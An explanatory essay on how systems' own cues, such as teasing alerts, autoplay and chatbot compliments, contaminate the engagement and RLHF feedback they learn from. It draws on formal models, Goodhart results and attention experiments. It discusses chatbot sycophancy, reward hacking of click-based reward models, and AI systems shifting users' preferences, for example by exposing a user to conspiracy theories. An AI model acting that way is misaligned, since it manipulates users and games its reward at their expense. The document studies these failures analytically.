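# Reflexive reactions counted as approval: how a system's own cues distort the feedback it learns from

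## How a system's own cues enter the data it learns from

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, improve by recording what people do and adjusting to it. Services that send phone alerts and many chatbots do the same. This method assumes that people click on, watch and praise the things they like, which is often true. It goes wrong when the system itself provokes the response, as when someone reaches for a phone because it buzzed or keeps watching because the next episode started. If the software logs those responses as approval, training on the log produces a system that provokes more of them, whether or not anybody is better off.

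A *cue* is anything a system does that invites a response, such as an alert, autoplay, a farewell or a closing question. A *reflexive reaction* is a response a person makes before considering whether they want to. *Considered approval* is the judgement the same person would give after thinking about it or seeing what came of it. The *feedback signal* is the recorded behaviour or rating that developers use to judge or train the system, and *contamination* is the part of that signal that comes from the cue rather than from considered approval.

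Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the mistake with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party eats nearly all of them, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. Like the well-meaning host, a platform designed only to make its users happy can still go wrong if it is built on the assumption that what they do is what they want.

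### The loop

The process has four steps.

1. The system issues a cue.
2. A person reacts.
3. The software logs the reaction as approval.
4. The developers, or an automatic training process, change the system so that it earns more reactions of that kind.

Then the changed system issues the next cue. The error enters at the logging step and grows through training. It would do little harm if nothing used the log.

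The log contains two kinds of feedback. *Explicit feedback* is input people give to express a preference, such as a rating or a tap on "Not interested". *Implicit feedback* is everything else they do, such as clicking, watching or saving, from which the system infers a preference. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because it takes no extra effort from the user. Companies add it up as *engagement*, which includes clicks, watch time, session length and replies.

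Papers disagree on where explicit feedback ends and implicit feedback begins. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) counts a "like" as explicit, while Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count it as implicit. Li and colleagues also interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and many used supposedly implicit signals to communicate with the feed. Twenty deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to teach it what to leave out, and 14 deliberately clicked to get more of the same. A click may therefore be a deliberate instruction or not, and the log entry looks the same either way. The explicit or implicit label also doesn't show which records to distrust, because an explicit thumbs-up may be contaminated if the user was reacting to a compliment, and a deliberate skip is sound even though it is classed as implicit.

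Chatbots usually learn from feedback through a second model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings or reactions, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage: the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings traditionally come from paid annotators, but can also come from users' thumbs, hearts, clicks or copying. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The resulting fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

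A reward model can also score any number of new replies without a live user reacting to each one. If cues produced some of the reactions it learned to predict, it will give high scores to replies containing those cues.

### Two alerts

In an invented example, a news app words an alert in two ways and sends each version to 1,000 people. The plain version names the story, while the teasing version leaves out the one fact readers need to decide whether to open it.

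| Version | Taps logged | Welcome on reflection | Unwelcome on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Teasing | 120 | 40 | 80 |

A system trained on taps selects the teasing version. Logged approval doubles, so the change looks like a big success on a dashboard that shows only taps, but considered approval falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40.

The count ranks the versions incorrectly because the number of unwelcome taps depends on the wording, which is what the system chooses. If both versions had drawn 10 unwelcome taps, the count would have overstated approval but still ranked them correctly.

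Comparing against people who received no alert doesn't help either. The *incremental effect* of a cue, also called uplift, is the difference it makes to behaviour compared with not sending it. If nobody would have opened the story without an alert, the incremental effects are 60 taps and 120 taps, and the teasing version again scores higher. This happens because uplift includes all the taps the cue caused, even the unwelcome ones.

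Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs a system with the same structure. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes several alerts for each video, in styles that include suspense, emotion and practical advice. The company compares wordings in an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of a product. It uses the results to train a reward model that predicts which of two wordings will get the higher click rate, and it sends the predicted winner. The click rate was 14.08 percent higher than for the machine-written alerts that the new system replaced.

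That figure doesn't show that the extra taps were unwelcome, or that taps favour suspense in particular. As a partial safeguard, an old alert qualified as a training example for the writing model only if, among other things, its long-view rate topped 50 percent and its "hate" rate stayed under 1 percent. This should weed out bait that people abandon at once. But the reward model, which makes the final choice, learned from click rates alone. Bie and colleagues report that idols' names and specific numbers raise clicks a good deal, and warn that a writing model trained directly on the reward model's scores could learn to insert them whether or not they match the video. That would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For now they use the reward model only to choose among finished candidates.

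A company can also subtract something for disapproval. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe the software that decides whether and when to send alerts on Douyin, ByteDance's video app with over a billion users. Its goal is to maximise the sum, over the rest of the day, of

r⁺ − λr⁻

where r⁺ is 1 when the user becomes active, r⁻ is 1 when the user switches alerts off, and λ is a weight that the developers varied between 0 and 1 in training. In a 14-day A/B test the number of days on which users were active rose by 0.28 percent and the number of people switching alerts off fell by 1.9 percent. The part of the software that plans the timing also cut the share of alerts arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36 percent. So the loop doesn't always end in more buzzing.

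Still, someone who opens the app, regrets it and leaves the alerts on scores the same as someone who was glad to be back. If each tap in the invented example counts as one return to the app, the formula favors the plain alert only when the teasing one makes more than 60 extra people switch alerts off, even with λ at 1. Most regret is much too mild to make someone do that, so it doesn't affect the reward.

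### How involuntary is each reaction?

The word "involuntary" gets attached to at least five different reactions, and people have very different amounts of control over them.

Orienting to a sound is a reflex. A new event draws attention, with measurable changes in the body, before the person decides anything. Zimmer and Richter (2022), in *Novelty detection and orienting*, played 144 volunteers six softly spoken digits, 16 seconds apart, and then a new sound, the number ten played backwards. To count as a measure of the involuntary response, a bodily reaction has to fade as similar sounds repeat and return when the sound changes. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, qualified, but heart rate did not because it also depended on which digits the experimenters had told people to listen for.

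An alert tone that never leads to anything useful should therefore draw less attention with repetition, and a system that relied on orienting would have to keep supplying novelty. The reflex also ends early, covering only the turn of attention. Zimmer and Richter explain that voluntary attention can then take over once the person recognises something that matters to their goals. Reaching for the phone and tapping come later still.

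Logs rarely capture anything this early, though some research is getting closer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze to train reward models for language models. Some of the mouse signal's value seems to come from scrolling, which only long replies require, so the reply's length helped produce the signal.

A habitual tap is learned. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, describe a habit as a mental link between a recurring cue (a notification, the app icon, the couch, boredom) and a practised response, which the cue brings to mind with little deliberation. They found that occasional Facebook posters posted more after others reacted to their last post, while habitual posters kept to their usual rate. But habit mainly starts the action. People may open the app and click on the text box automatically,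 but they usually have to think about what to write.

Habitual checking doesn't require an alert. Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021), in *Why are smartphones disruptive?*, gave wearable cameras to 37 people and collected 200 hours of footage containing 1,130 phone interactions. Users started 89 percent of these unprompted, and alerts prompted the other 11 percent, according to LSE's *We engage with our phones every five minutes new study shows* (2020). The sample is small and young (21 to 29), but the result is a reason not to attribute all phone use to alerts. Anderson and Wood later surveyed 1,204 US adults about Instagram and found that habit, rather than addiction, explained most users' excessive use, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*.

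Autoplay also adds an episode's worth of watch time to the log when the viewer does nothing to stop it. Kleinberg and colleagues model this as an impulsive self that moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide. But the viewer can stop at any moment, so this is closer to inertia than to reflex, and "reaction" is a slightly loose term for it.

A chatbot ends its message with a question, and the user answers because ignoring a question feels rude. The user words the answer deliberately but may never have considered whether they wanted the conversation to continue. A developer who treats continued conversation as a good sign will record that they wanted it to.

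Warmth after praise is even less like a reflex. When a chatbot compliments someone's business plan, the person may feel well disposed and press the heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, noticed at Meta that hearts often close a conversation on a warm note. The feeling is genuine, and the reply caused it. The heart counts as contamination only to the extent that the person would take it back on reflection, say after learning that the plan was poor.

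Only orienting is a reflex in the strict sense. The other four are reflexive in a looser sense. People can do them before considering whether they want to, but they could have done otherwise. Evidence about one of these reactions doesn't apply to the rest. For example, a laboratory finding that a buzz captures attention is not evidence that people can't help pressing a heart.

An automatic tap can still be welcome. Many of the 50 welcome taps on the plain alert might have been as thoughtless as the unwelcome ones. If someone would approve of their tap afterwards, it is no problem for the system that learns from it, even if they tapped without thinking.

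### Noise, exposure bias and changed preferences

Engineers have long known that clicks are unreliable, and they can correct well for some of the causes. Those corrections mostly don't address contamination by the system's own cues.

*Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) lists curiosity, an attractive thumbnail and plain mistakes as reasons for a click without real interest, and treats them all as noise. Mistakes are largely random noise, which is the easiest case because they fall on good and bad items more or less alike and average out with enough data. More data doesn't remove the pull of a thumbnail. Sending the teasing alert to a million people would measure its 12 percent tap rate very precisely, but the rate would be no closer to the 4 percent who were glad they tapped. The paper's remedy is to blend each recorded label with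 the model's own prediction. That should reduce the effect of a stray click, which the model would not have predicted. But a model can learn to predict the clicks that a teasing thumbnail reliably produces, and then the blending leaves them in place.

Exposure bias comes from what people had the chance to see. Search engines and feeds record clicks on items they have already ranked, so an item may collect clicks because it sat at the top. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025) offers one way to separate the effect of an item's position from that of its merit. The alert example has no such bias to correct, because the teasing version did better even though each version went to 1,000 people.

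A related bias arises because some replies attract feedback more readily than others: people copy a useful factual answer but seldom copy a bit of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, correct for this with a simple rule,

Y = Y* × T

where Y is the recorded reaction, Y* is 1 if the user truly likes the reply, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback at all. The rule deals sensibly with silence, since a reply that nobody copied may still have pleased people. But it makes a recorded reaction impossible unless the user truly liked the reply. Applied to the teasing alert, it would enter all 80 unwelcome taps as true liking. The experiments could not have exposed the gap, because Wang and colleagues generated their implicit feedback from rated datasets using that same rule.

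Lastly, a system may change what people want. Someone who receives gossipy alerts for a year may come to enjoy gossip, and say so after thinking it over. Their taps then match their considered approval, and the remaining worry is whether the company should have changed their preferences. Contamination, by contrast, leaves preferences unchanged. Anderson and Wood had to tell the two apart in their study, since habitual posters might have ignored other people's reactions because they no longer cared about them. They asked the habitual posters, who said they did care. The same check would work for the alerts. If the 80 people who regretted their tap in January still regret such taps in December, their preferences haven't changed, however often they tapped in between.

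## Formal models of users who act before they decide

A person who taps an alert and then regrets it has wanted two incompatible things within a few seconds. Most models of users can't represent this conflict because they treat what people do as what they prefer, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. The potato-chip story comes from a paper that drops this assumption and works out the consequences.

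Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two systems. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. *System 2* is reflective, looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. The names come from psychology, but the model doesn't depend on any theory of how the mind is organised.

The user watches a stream of items, say short videos, and after each one the following happens.

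- With probability p the item appeals to system 1, and the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.
- Otherwise system 2 gets to choose between staying and leaving.
- Separately, system 2 still wants more with probability q. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.

An item that system 2 still wants is worth v on average. Every item, wanted or not, also takes up time that would be worth W if the user spent it on something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content and q its *span*.

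A session therefore has two stretches. The first lasts for as long as system 2 wants more, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then comes an overrun, in which system 2 is done but can't leave until some item fails to hook system 1. The overrun averages p/(1 − p) items. Adding up,

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × (expected session length)

The utility is system 2's. The user can foresee it, and if it is negative, they never open the app and both quantities drop to zero.

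If q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, System 2 wants ten items and gains 10 from them. The rest of the outcome depends on p.

| p | Overrun (items) | Session length (items) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 29, if the user came | −9, so the user stays away |

Sessions are longest at p = 10/11, where they reach 20 items and the user's gain is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the user's gain is always zero at the setting with the longest sessions. A team that kept raising p would see engagement climb steadily until the user quit, much like the heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

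The platform in this model aims only to maximize system 2's utility, and would choose p = 0 if it could observe that utility. But it sees only session length, which it interprets as enjoyment. An average session of 19 items can come from the third row of the table, where the user gains 1, or from content with no pull on system 1 and a span long enough that users want all 19 items, in which case they gain 19. Examining the full distribution of session lengths may not help, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. A well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that re-ranks the feed by past activity, would have the same problem.

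The user's only protection is deciding not to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that clips embedded in other apps bypass that decision, because people encounter them without choosing to visit. Tapping an alert out of habit would presumably bypass it too. When the decision is bypassed, the outcome in the last row of the table occurs, and the platform logs 29 items as a success.

### When engagement and utility rise together

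A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing things it can observe, such as topics, lengths and thumbnails. Each choice produces some combination of the three, and the *content manifold* is the set of combinations available. If a platform can only move towards better videos with longer span, engagement and utility rise together, and maximising one maximises the other. If it can only move towards greater moreishness, the result is the one shown in the table above.

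Real content probably mixes the two, because videos that are hard to stop watching are often more fun as well. Suppose v climbs from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q and W as before. Utility then rises from 10 to a peak of 14.7 at p ≈ 0.68, and falls to zero at p ≈ 0.95. Sessions grow only from 10 items to about 12 as utility rises to its peak, then to almost 30 as it falls to zero. So a little moreishness is good for this user, but nearly all the growth in engagement comes while utility is falling.

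Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, the most engaging content has either higher moreishness, or longer span and lower value. The second case doesn't involve impulse. In Raghavan's summary of the work, someone looking for a tutorial is better off with one clear video than with a string of confusing ones, but the confusing ones take longer to watch. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise derives large losses from optimising engagement in a model where users pick the best option they are shown. Most users in the model like popular content, while a minority prefer niche content. A gap between engagement and welfare is therefore not enough to show that reflexive reactions caused it.

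A theorem also shows that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, value v stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best available sessions last ten items, the theorem limits the user's loss to about 1.1 units of utility out of roughly 10.

Autoplay raises p, because the next item starts before system 2 regains control. The effect on session length is larger for content with a high p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about a seventh of an item to the average session, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five items. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that if autoplay lifts viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference depends on an assumption about what autoplay does, which the viewing data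 can't confirm.

A suggested break has the opposite effect. It can be modeled as an item that has no value and no pull and leaves the user's appetite for content unchanged. If a break replaces every tenth video and p is 0.9, sessions shrink from 19 items to about 15, counting the breaks, and utility rises from 1 to 4.6. If p is 0.1, the same breaks reduce utility slightly, from 9.9 to 8.8.

### Users who steer, and users who rate

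In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can stay or leave, but they don't try to train the platform. Real users sometimes do, as when people on Douyin swipe past posts to shape their feed. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must look for this to be worth the effort.

In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to open each item, system 1 determines how long the user then stays, and the algorithm recommends whatever gets the most time. Say a tempting item holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five. System 2 must refuse the tempting item more than half the time before the algorithm will switch, and each refusal gives up whatever smaller reward the item offered. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while those who don't end up serving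 its objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, shortens this horizon considerably, because people can then show disinterest without refusing the item.

Asking for ratings is another option, but in the model from *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), ratings can still favor the more tempting item. Each item has an *enrichment* value and a *temptation* value, and people choose by a weighted average of the two. They also rate by a weighted average, but with more weight on enrichment, because rating involves more reflection than choosing. If a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, and a reality show has 3 and 9, the documentary gets the higher rating only when enrichment has more than about 58 percent of the weight.

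Recommending whatever is most enriching is not enough either. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

### Why more data doesn't solve it

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, extend the argument beyond media platforms. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The pantry never runs out of milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to manage this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with a growing number of large bags. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner would rather not have it.

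They call this an *inversion problem* because the goal is to infer a mental state, which the data don't record, from behaviour. A platform needs psychology to do this, just as a submarine crew needs physics to infer the shape of the sea floor from echoes. More data alone will only improve the prediction of behaviour.

The main real-world case is an earlier audit of Facebook. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, even after allowing for interest in the content, although users said they valued these posts about as much as those from friends of their own group. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. The two tools differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that less deliberate choices cause the bias. A laboratory version supports that explanation, since time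 pressure seemed to increase the bias.

Prediction is only half of the loop, because the platform also selects. Let A be the considered approval an item would earn and C the extra score that its cue produces, so that the log records M = A + C. Measure everything from its average, and assume that A and C are independent and normally distributed. If the platform picks an item with score m, the approval it should expect is

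E[A | M = m] = m × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(C))

The best linear prediction of A from M has slope Cov(A, M)/Var(M). Independence makes the covariance equal to Var(A), and when the variables are normal, the line gives the exact expected value of A for each M. Selecting for higher M therefore raises expected approval by only a fraction of the gain in M, equal to approval's share of the variance.

Suppose Var(A) is 1 and Var(C) is 3, and a company tests 100 wordings of an alert and keeps the top scorer. The winner will beat the average by about 5 points, of which 1.25 come from approval and 3.75 from the cue. Selecting on approval itself would have raised approval by 2.5 points.

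The formula is the same for any independent error, including plain noise. With enough users, noise averages out and approval's share approaches one, but a cue effect stays the same size. A wording that won by luck also falls back in the next test, whereas one that won by its cue keeps winning, and the next round of selection builds on it. If ten rounds each found as much new variation, the alerts would have gained 12.5 points of approval and 37.5 points of cue effect.

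*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula for reward models, where it describes one form of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. It also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh human feedback between rounds doesn't remove this part of the loss.

Approval still rises in this simple case. Three quarters of the apparent improvement isn't real, but nobody is worse off. The teasing alert, by contrast, cut welcome taps from 50 to 40, and a drop like that requires a further condition.

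Strong cues may go with poor content. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that approval and the cue effect are independent. If a is the variance of approval, b the variance of the cue effect and c their covariance, approval's share of a very high score is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This share is negative when c is below −a, which is possible only if cue effects vary more than approval does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, approval falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

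A few cues may instead have enormous effects. When errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure can then become negatively correlated with the goal, and suggests that feedback loops between an algorithm and its surroundings may themselves produce heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that harder selection keeps producing real gains if the error is independent of the goal, its tails are light enough, and the goal has no upper limit. Finding out which case describes alerts or chatbot replies requires measurement, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

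### When the system can change the judge

In all of these models, the user's considered approval is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses AI systems whose actions can change that approval. In standard reinforcement learning, the AI acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can shift θ, so the same step may earn a different score under a different θ. Since θ includes emotions, the framework also covers a user pressing a heart button after a compliment.

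In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores every later one at +100. Whether the AI should show him the theories depends on whether it counts the scores he gives before the change or after it.

| Whose judgement counts | Where something similar is in use | Best policy towards Bob |
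|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Recommenders trained on engagement over time | Expose him, if planning more than two steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | RLHF for chatbots, on one reading | Expose him, even when planning a single step |
| Bob's at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it | Leave him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keep him one |
| That of every self he could become | A proposal by Carroll and colleagues | Leave him alone |

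The objective in the last row permits a policy only if every possible Bob would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects him, but in many settings it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is impractically cautious.

Making the AI short-sighted doesn't fix this. Bob is safer with a system that plans only a step or two ahead and scores each moment as he feels it, because within that span the first exposure lowers the score more than later moments raise it. But clickbait raises the score immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it.

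In these toy examples, the AI already knows how people will react. The examples prove that such failures can occur, but not how often. Other researchers have studied that question by training chatbots on simulated users.

### Which self counts

The two-system model counts only system 2's utility, and Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat system 2's preferences as the true ones. The main objection is that this is a value judgement. Someone who planned to read all evening and watched videos instead did enjoy the videos, and it isn't obvious why only the planner's preferences should count. The choice also affects the arithmetic. At p = 0.95, the 19 overrun items each subtract 1 from the total and add nothing. Crediting system 1's enjoyment at half a unit for each of them raises the total from −9 to +0.5.

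*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al.) defines preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, but concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". It also grants that automatic responses are usually valuable and sometimes better than deliberate ones. The pantry owner in its example still wants some Doritos, and the small bags were a compromise between impulse and deliberate choice that the pantry undid.

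This makes system 2's authority a stipulation, which is reasonable as long as readers know it. Much of the analysis holds without it. Session length still doesn't show which system kept the user watching, and the prediction that people will avoid very moreish platforms is about behaviour, so someone with no view about true selves could test it. The step from "system 2 would have left" to "the user was worse off" does depend on the stipulation. Anwar and colleagues avoid talk of inner selves by defining enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise, but someone still has to decide what that is.

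Carroll and colleagues argue that formal structure alone may not settle the matter, because the same numbers can fit a very different situation. Suppose the AI nags Bob into exercise that he hates at first but is later glad he did. The scores could still be −100 and then +100, but in this case many people would want the AI to go ahead.

Siding with the reflective self can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him at it, although by then he hates it. Asking him afterwards would have revealed the mistake, but Bob, if asked afterwards, would have approved of the conspiracy theories. So approval given after careful thought may differ from approval given after seeing the consequences when the system has changed the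 person in between. The two will usually agree about a teasing alert, since few people want to be tricked into a tap, whether they are asked before or after.

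## Laboratory experiments on what an alert does to attention

The formal models assume that some cues act on people before they have decided anything. Psychologists have tested part of this assumption for alerts by interrupting people who are busy with something else and measuring what happens in the next few seconds. Alerts often take attention from people who are trying to ignore them, but the effect is sometimes tiny, and it depends a good deal on whose alert it is and how often they have heard it. Hardly any of these experiments tested whether people can then stop themselves from tapping the alert.

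### The orienting response

Psychologists call the reflexive turn towards a new event the *orienting response*. The muscles tense, sweating increases, the heart slows and the pupils widen. Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, describes these changes as the body preparing for whatever may happen next. In the mental counterpart, *attention capture*, attention moves to the new event even though the person meant to keep it elsewhere.

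A leading explanation of the orienting response comes from the psychophysiologist E. N. Sokolov. As *The mechanism of dishabituation* summarises Sokolov's theory, the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, and the response occurs when something doesn't match the model. That would explain why the response fades with repetition, since a repeated sound becomes part of the model. To check that the fading is learning and not fatigue, researchers play a different sound and then the old one again. If the old sound now gets a stronger response than it did just before the interruption, fatigue can't explain the fading.

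According to *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures*, Sokolov also expected the response to depend on a sound's significance. For example, *Further characterization of "subject's own name (SON) negativity"* explains that a person's own name often captures attention even when a stranger whispers it, while most sounds have to stand out from the background. An alert may be significant in the same way, because it can mean that somebody has sent a message.

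The simplest way to measure an alert's effect on attention is reaction time. Participants do a task that needs quick answers, an alert arrives, and their next answers come later than usual. The delay includes everything that slowed the answers, even time spent wondering who was writing, so reaction time alone can't separate reflex from thought. Pupil size separates them a little better, because the widening from the orienting response peaks between half a second and one second after a sound and soon passes, whereas widening from effort or excitement is slower.

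Electrodes on the scalp give much finer timing. Researchers average the brain's electrical activity over many repetitions of a sound to get a sequence of waves. The *mismatch negativity* appears about a fifth of a second after an unexpected sound and is a sign that the brain has registered a change. It appears even when people are attending to something else. If the sound is surprising enough, the *P3a*, which researchers interpret as an involuntary shift of attention, follows at around three tenths of a second. *Steering Demands Diminish the Early-P3, Late-P3 and RON Components* describes a later wave that marks the return to the original task.

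### Ringtones and message sounds

Roye, Jacobsen and Schröger (2007), in *Personal significance is encoded automatically by the human brain*, tested whether people react more strongly to their own ringtone than to somebody else's by playing both to participants watching a subtitled film. As Uther, Cleveland and Jones (2018) summarise it in *Email Overload?*, the mismatch negativity and the P3a did not differ between the two ringtones, but only the person's own ringtone produced another wave after the mismatch negativity. So the first shift of attention didn't depend on whose phone it was. The brain still distinguished the two ringtones, although the participants had no reason to listen for the difference.

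People can learn this distinction fairly quickly. In *Discrimination of personally significant from nonsignificant sounds* (2013), Roye and colleagues trained people for a month to treat a new sound as personally significant. Afterwards, their brains responded differently to it than to an insignificant sound within about 200 milliseconds, even when both sounds were irrelevant to the task.

Uther and colleagues tested two common alerts, the Microsoft Outlook email tone and the Android whistle. To separate meaning from acoustics, they processed each alert into an unrecognisable sound of similar complexity. Fourteen university staff watched a documentary and ignored the sounds. The mismatch negativity was larger for the real alerts than for the processed versions, and larger for the whistle than for the Outlook tone, probably because the whistle was easier to tell apart from the background.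 But only the Outlook tone produced a P3a, apparently because the prospect of work email drew attention and the more conspicuous whistle didn't. With 14 participants, this result is suggestive at best.

The effect of an alert on performance can be very small. In *The hidden cost of a smartphone* (Upshaw, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), 69 students looked for a target letter after hearing either a phone's vibration or a similar artificial tone. They took 433 milliseconds on average to respond after the vibration and 430 after the tone, and error rates didn't differ. The slowdown had a *Cohen's d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results) of 0.04, well below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small.

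This design probably misses the first effect of an alert. The letter appeared more than two and a half seconds after the sound began, when the pupil's orienting response would already have passed, and the researchers also timed their brain recordings from the letter. Each participant heard the vibration 320 times, as a stock recording rather than the sound of their own phone. Upshaw and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Stothart and colleagues, which sent alerts to people's own phones, found faster responses but more errors, so someone looking only at reaction times would have concluded that the alerts helped.

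Louder interruptions disrupt attention more. Washington University in St. Louis' *Cell phone ringtones can pose major distraction, impair recall* (2009) describes experiments by Jill Shelton and colleagues at Louisiana State University. Shelton posed as a student in a lecture and let a phone ring in a handbag for about 30 seconds. Students later scored about 25 percent worse on material presented during the ringing, although the lecturer had just explained it and a slide showed it throughout. *Costly Cell Phones* reports a similar result from 71 students who watched a video. Those who heard a phone ring were also less likely to have the disrupted material in their notes, so at least some of the loss happened while they were listening rather than during recall.

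Half a minute of ringing in a lecture hall is more annoying than a short buzz, and scores fell further when Shelton rummaged frantically through the bag. The laboratory experiments were closer to an ordinary alert. Students did word-recognition tasks while the researchers played tones, standard rings and the university's fight song, which was heard all over campus that autumn because the football team was winning. The song slowed their decisions for longer than a standard ring did. With repetition, students learned to block out both, and those warned about the distraction recovered faster. People can evidently control some of the disruption, which fits Shelton's view that a ringing phone draws on both reflexive and deliberate attention.

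### Whose alert it is

In *Attention hijacked*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Fournier and colleagues tried to separate the reasons an alert disrupts people. A pop-up is visually salient because it appears suddenly and moves. People have also learned to associate alerts with messages, and the message may be for them. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*.

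The researchers randomly divided 180 university students into three groups of 60. Everyone did a *Stroop task*, in which the word "blue" might appear in red ink and the correct answer is "red". This takes effort because people read the word automatically. During the task, phone-style alerts popped up on the same screen. A cover story led one group to believe that their phones were synced to the computer and the alerts were their own. A second group saw realistic alerts but knew they weren't theirs, and a third saw blurred shapes that moved like alerts but were unreadable. Hendrick's *How Much Cognitive Damage Does A Phone Notification Actually Do?* gives the relative sizes of the effects.

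| Alerts on the screen | Sudden pop-up | Recognisable as a message | Believed to be one's own | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Yes | No | No | Barely significant |
| Someone else's | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Apparently one's own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largest (d = 0.62) |

Responses were slower for about seven seconds after an alert. That is how long the slowdown lasted, not how late each answer came.

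If the effects of visual salience, learned association and personal relevance simply add up, the slowing from blurred alerts reflects visual salience alone. The difference between blurred alerts and someone else's then reflects learned association, and the difference between someone else's and one's own reflects personal relevance. Both comparisons have a possible confound. Readable alerts also add words to the screen, and unwanted reading is what makes the Stroop task hard. Students who think their private messages are appearing on a researcher's computer may also worry about who else can see them. But results within the group that believed the alerts were their own also support the role of personal relevance, because alerts that stirred more emotion, or a stronger wish to check, slowed people for longer.

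Pupil size changed along with the delays. This evidence is weaker because pupils also respond to brightness, and a pop-up changes how bright the screen is.

The seven-second slowdown is far longer than an orienting response, which peaks within a second. The rest of it presumably includes wondering who has written and wanting to look. People don't exactly choose to have such thoughts, but they can cut them short, as the students Shelton had warned seem to have done. So the involuntary part of the disruption is probably brief and gradually gives way to a reaction people can partly control.

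Hendrick reports that the participants received over 150 alerts a day on average. At seven seconds each, those alerts would cause about 17 minutes of slower thinking a day if every alert arrived during demanding work and the effect never wore off.

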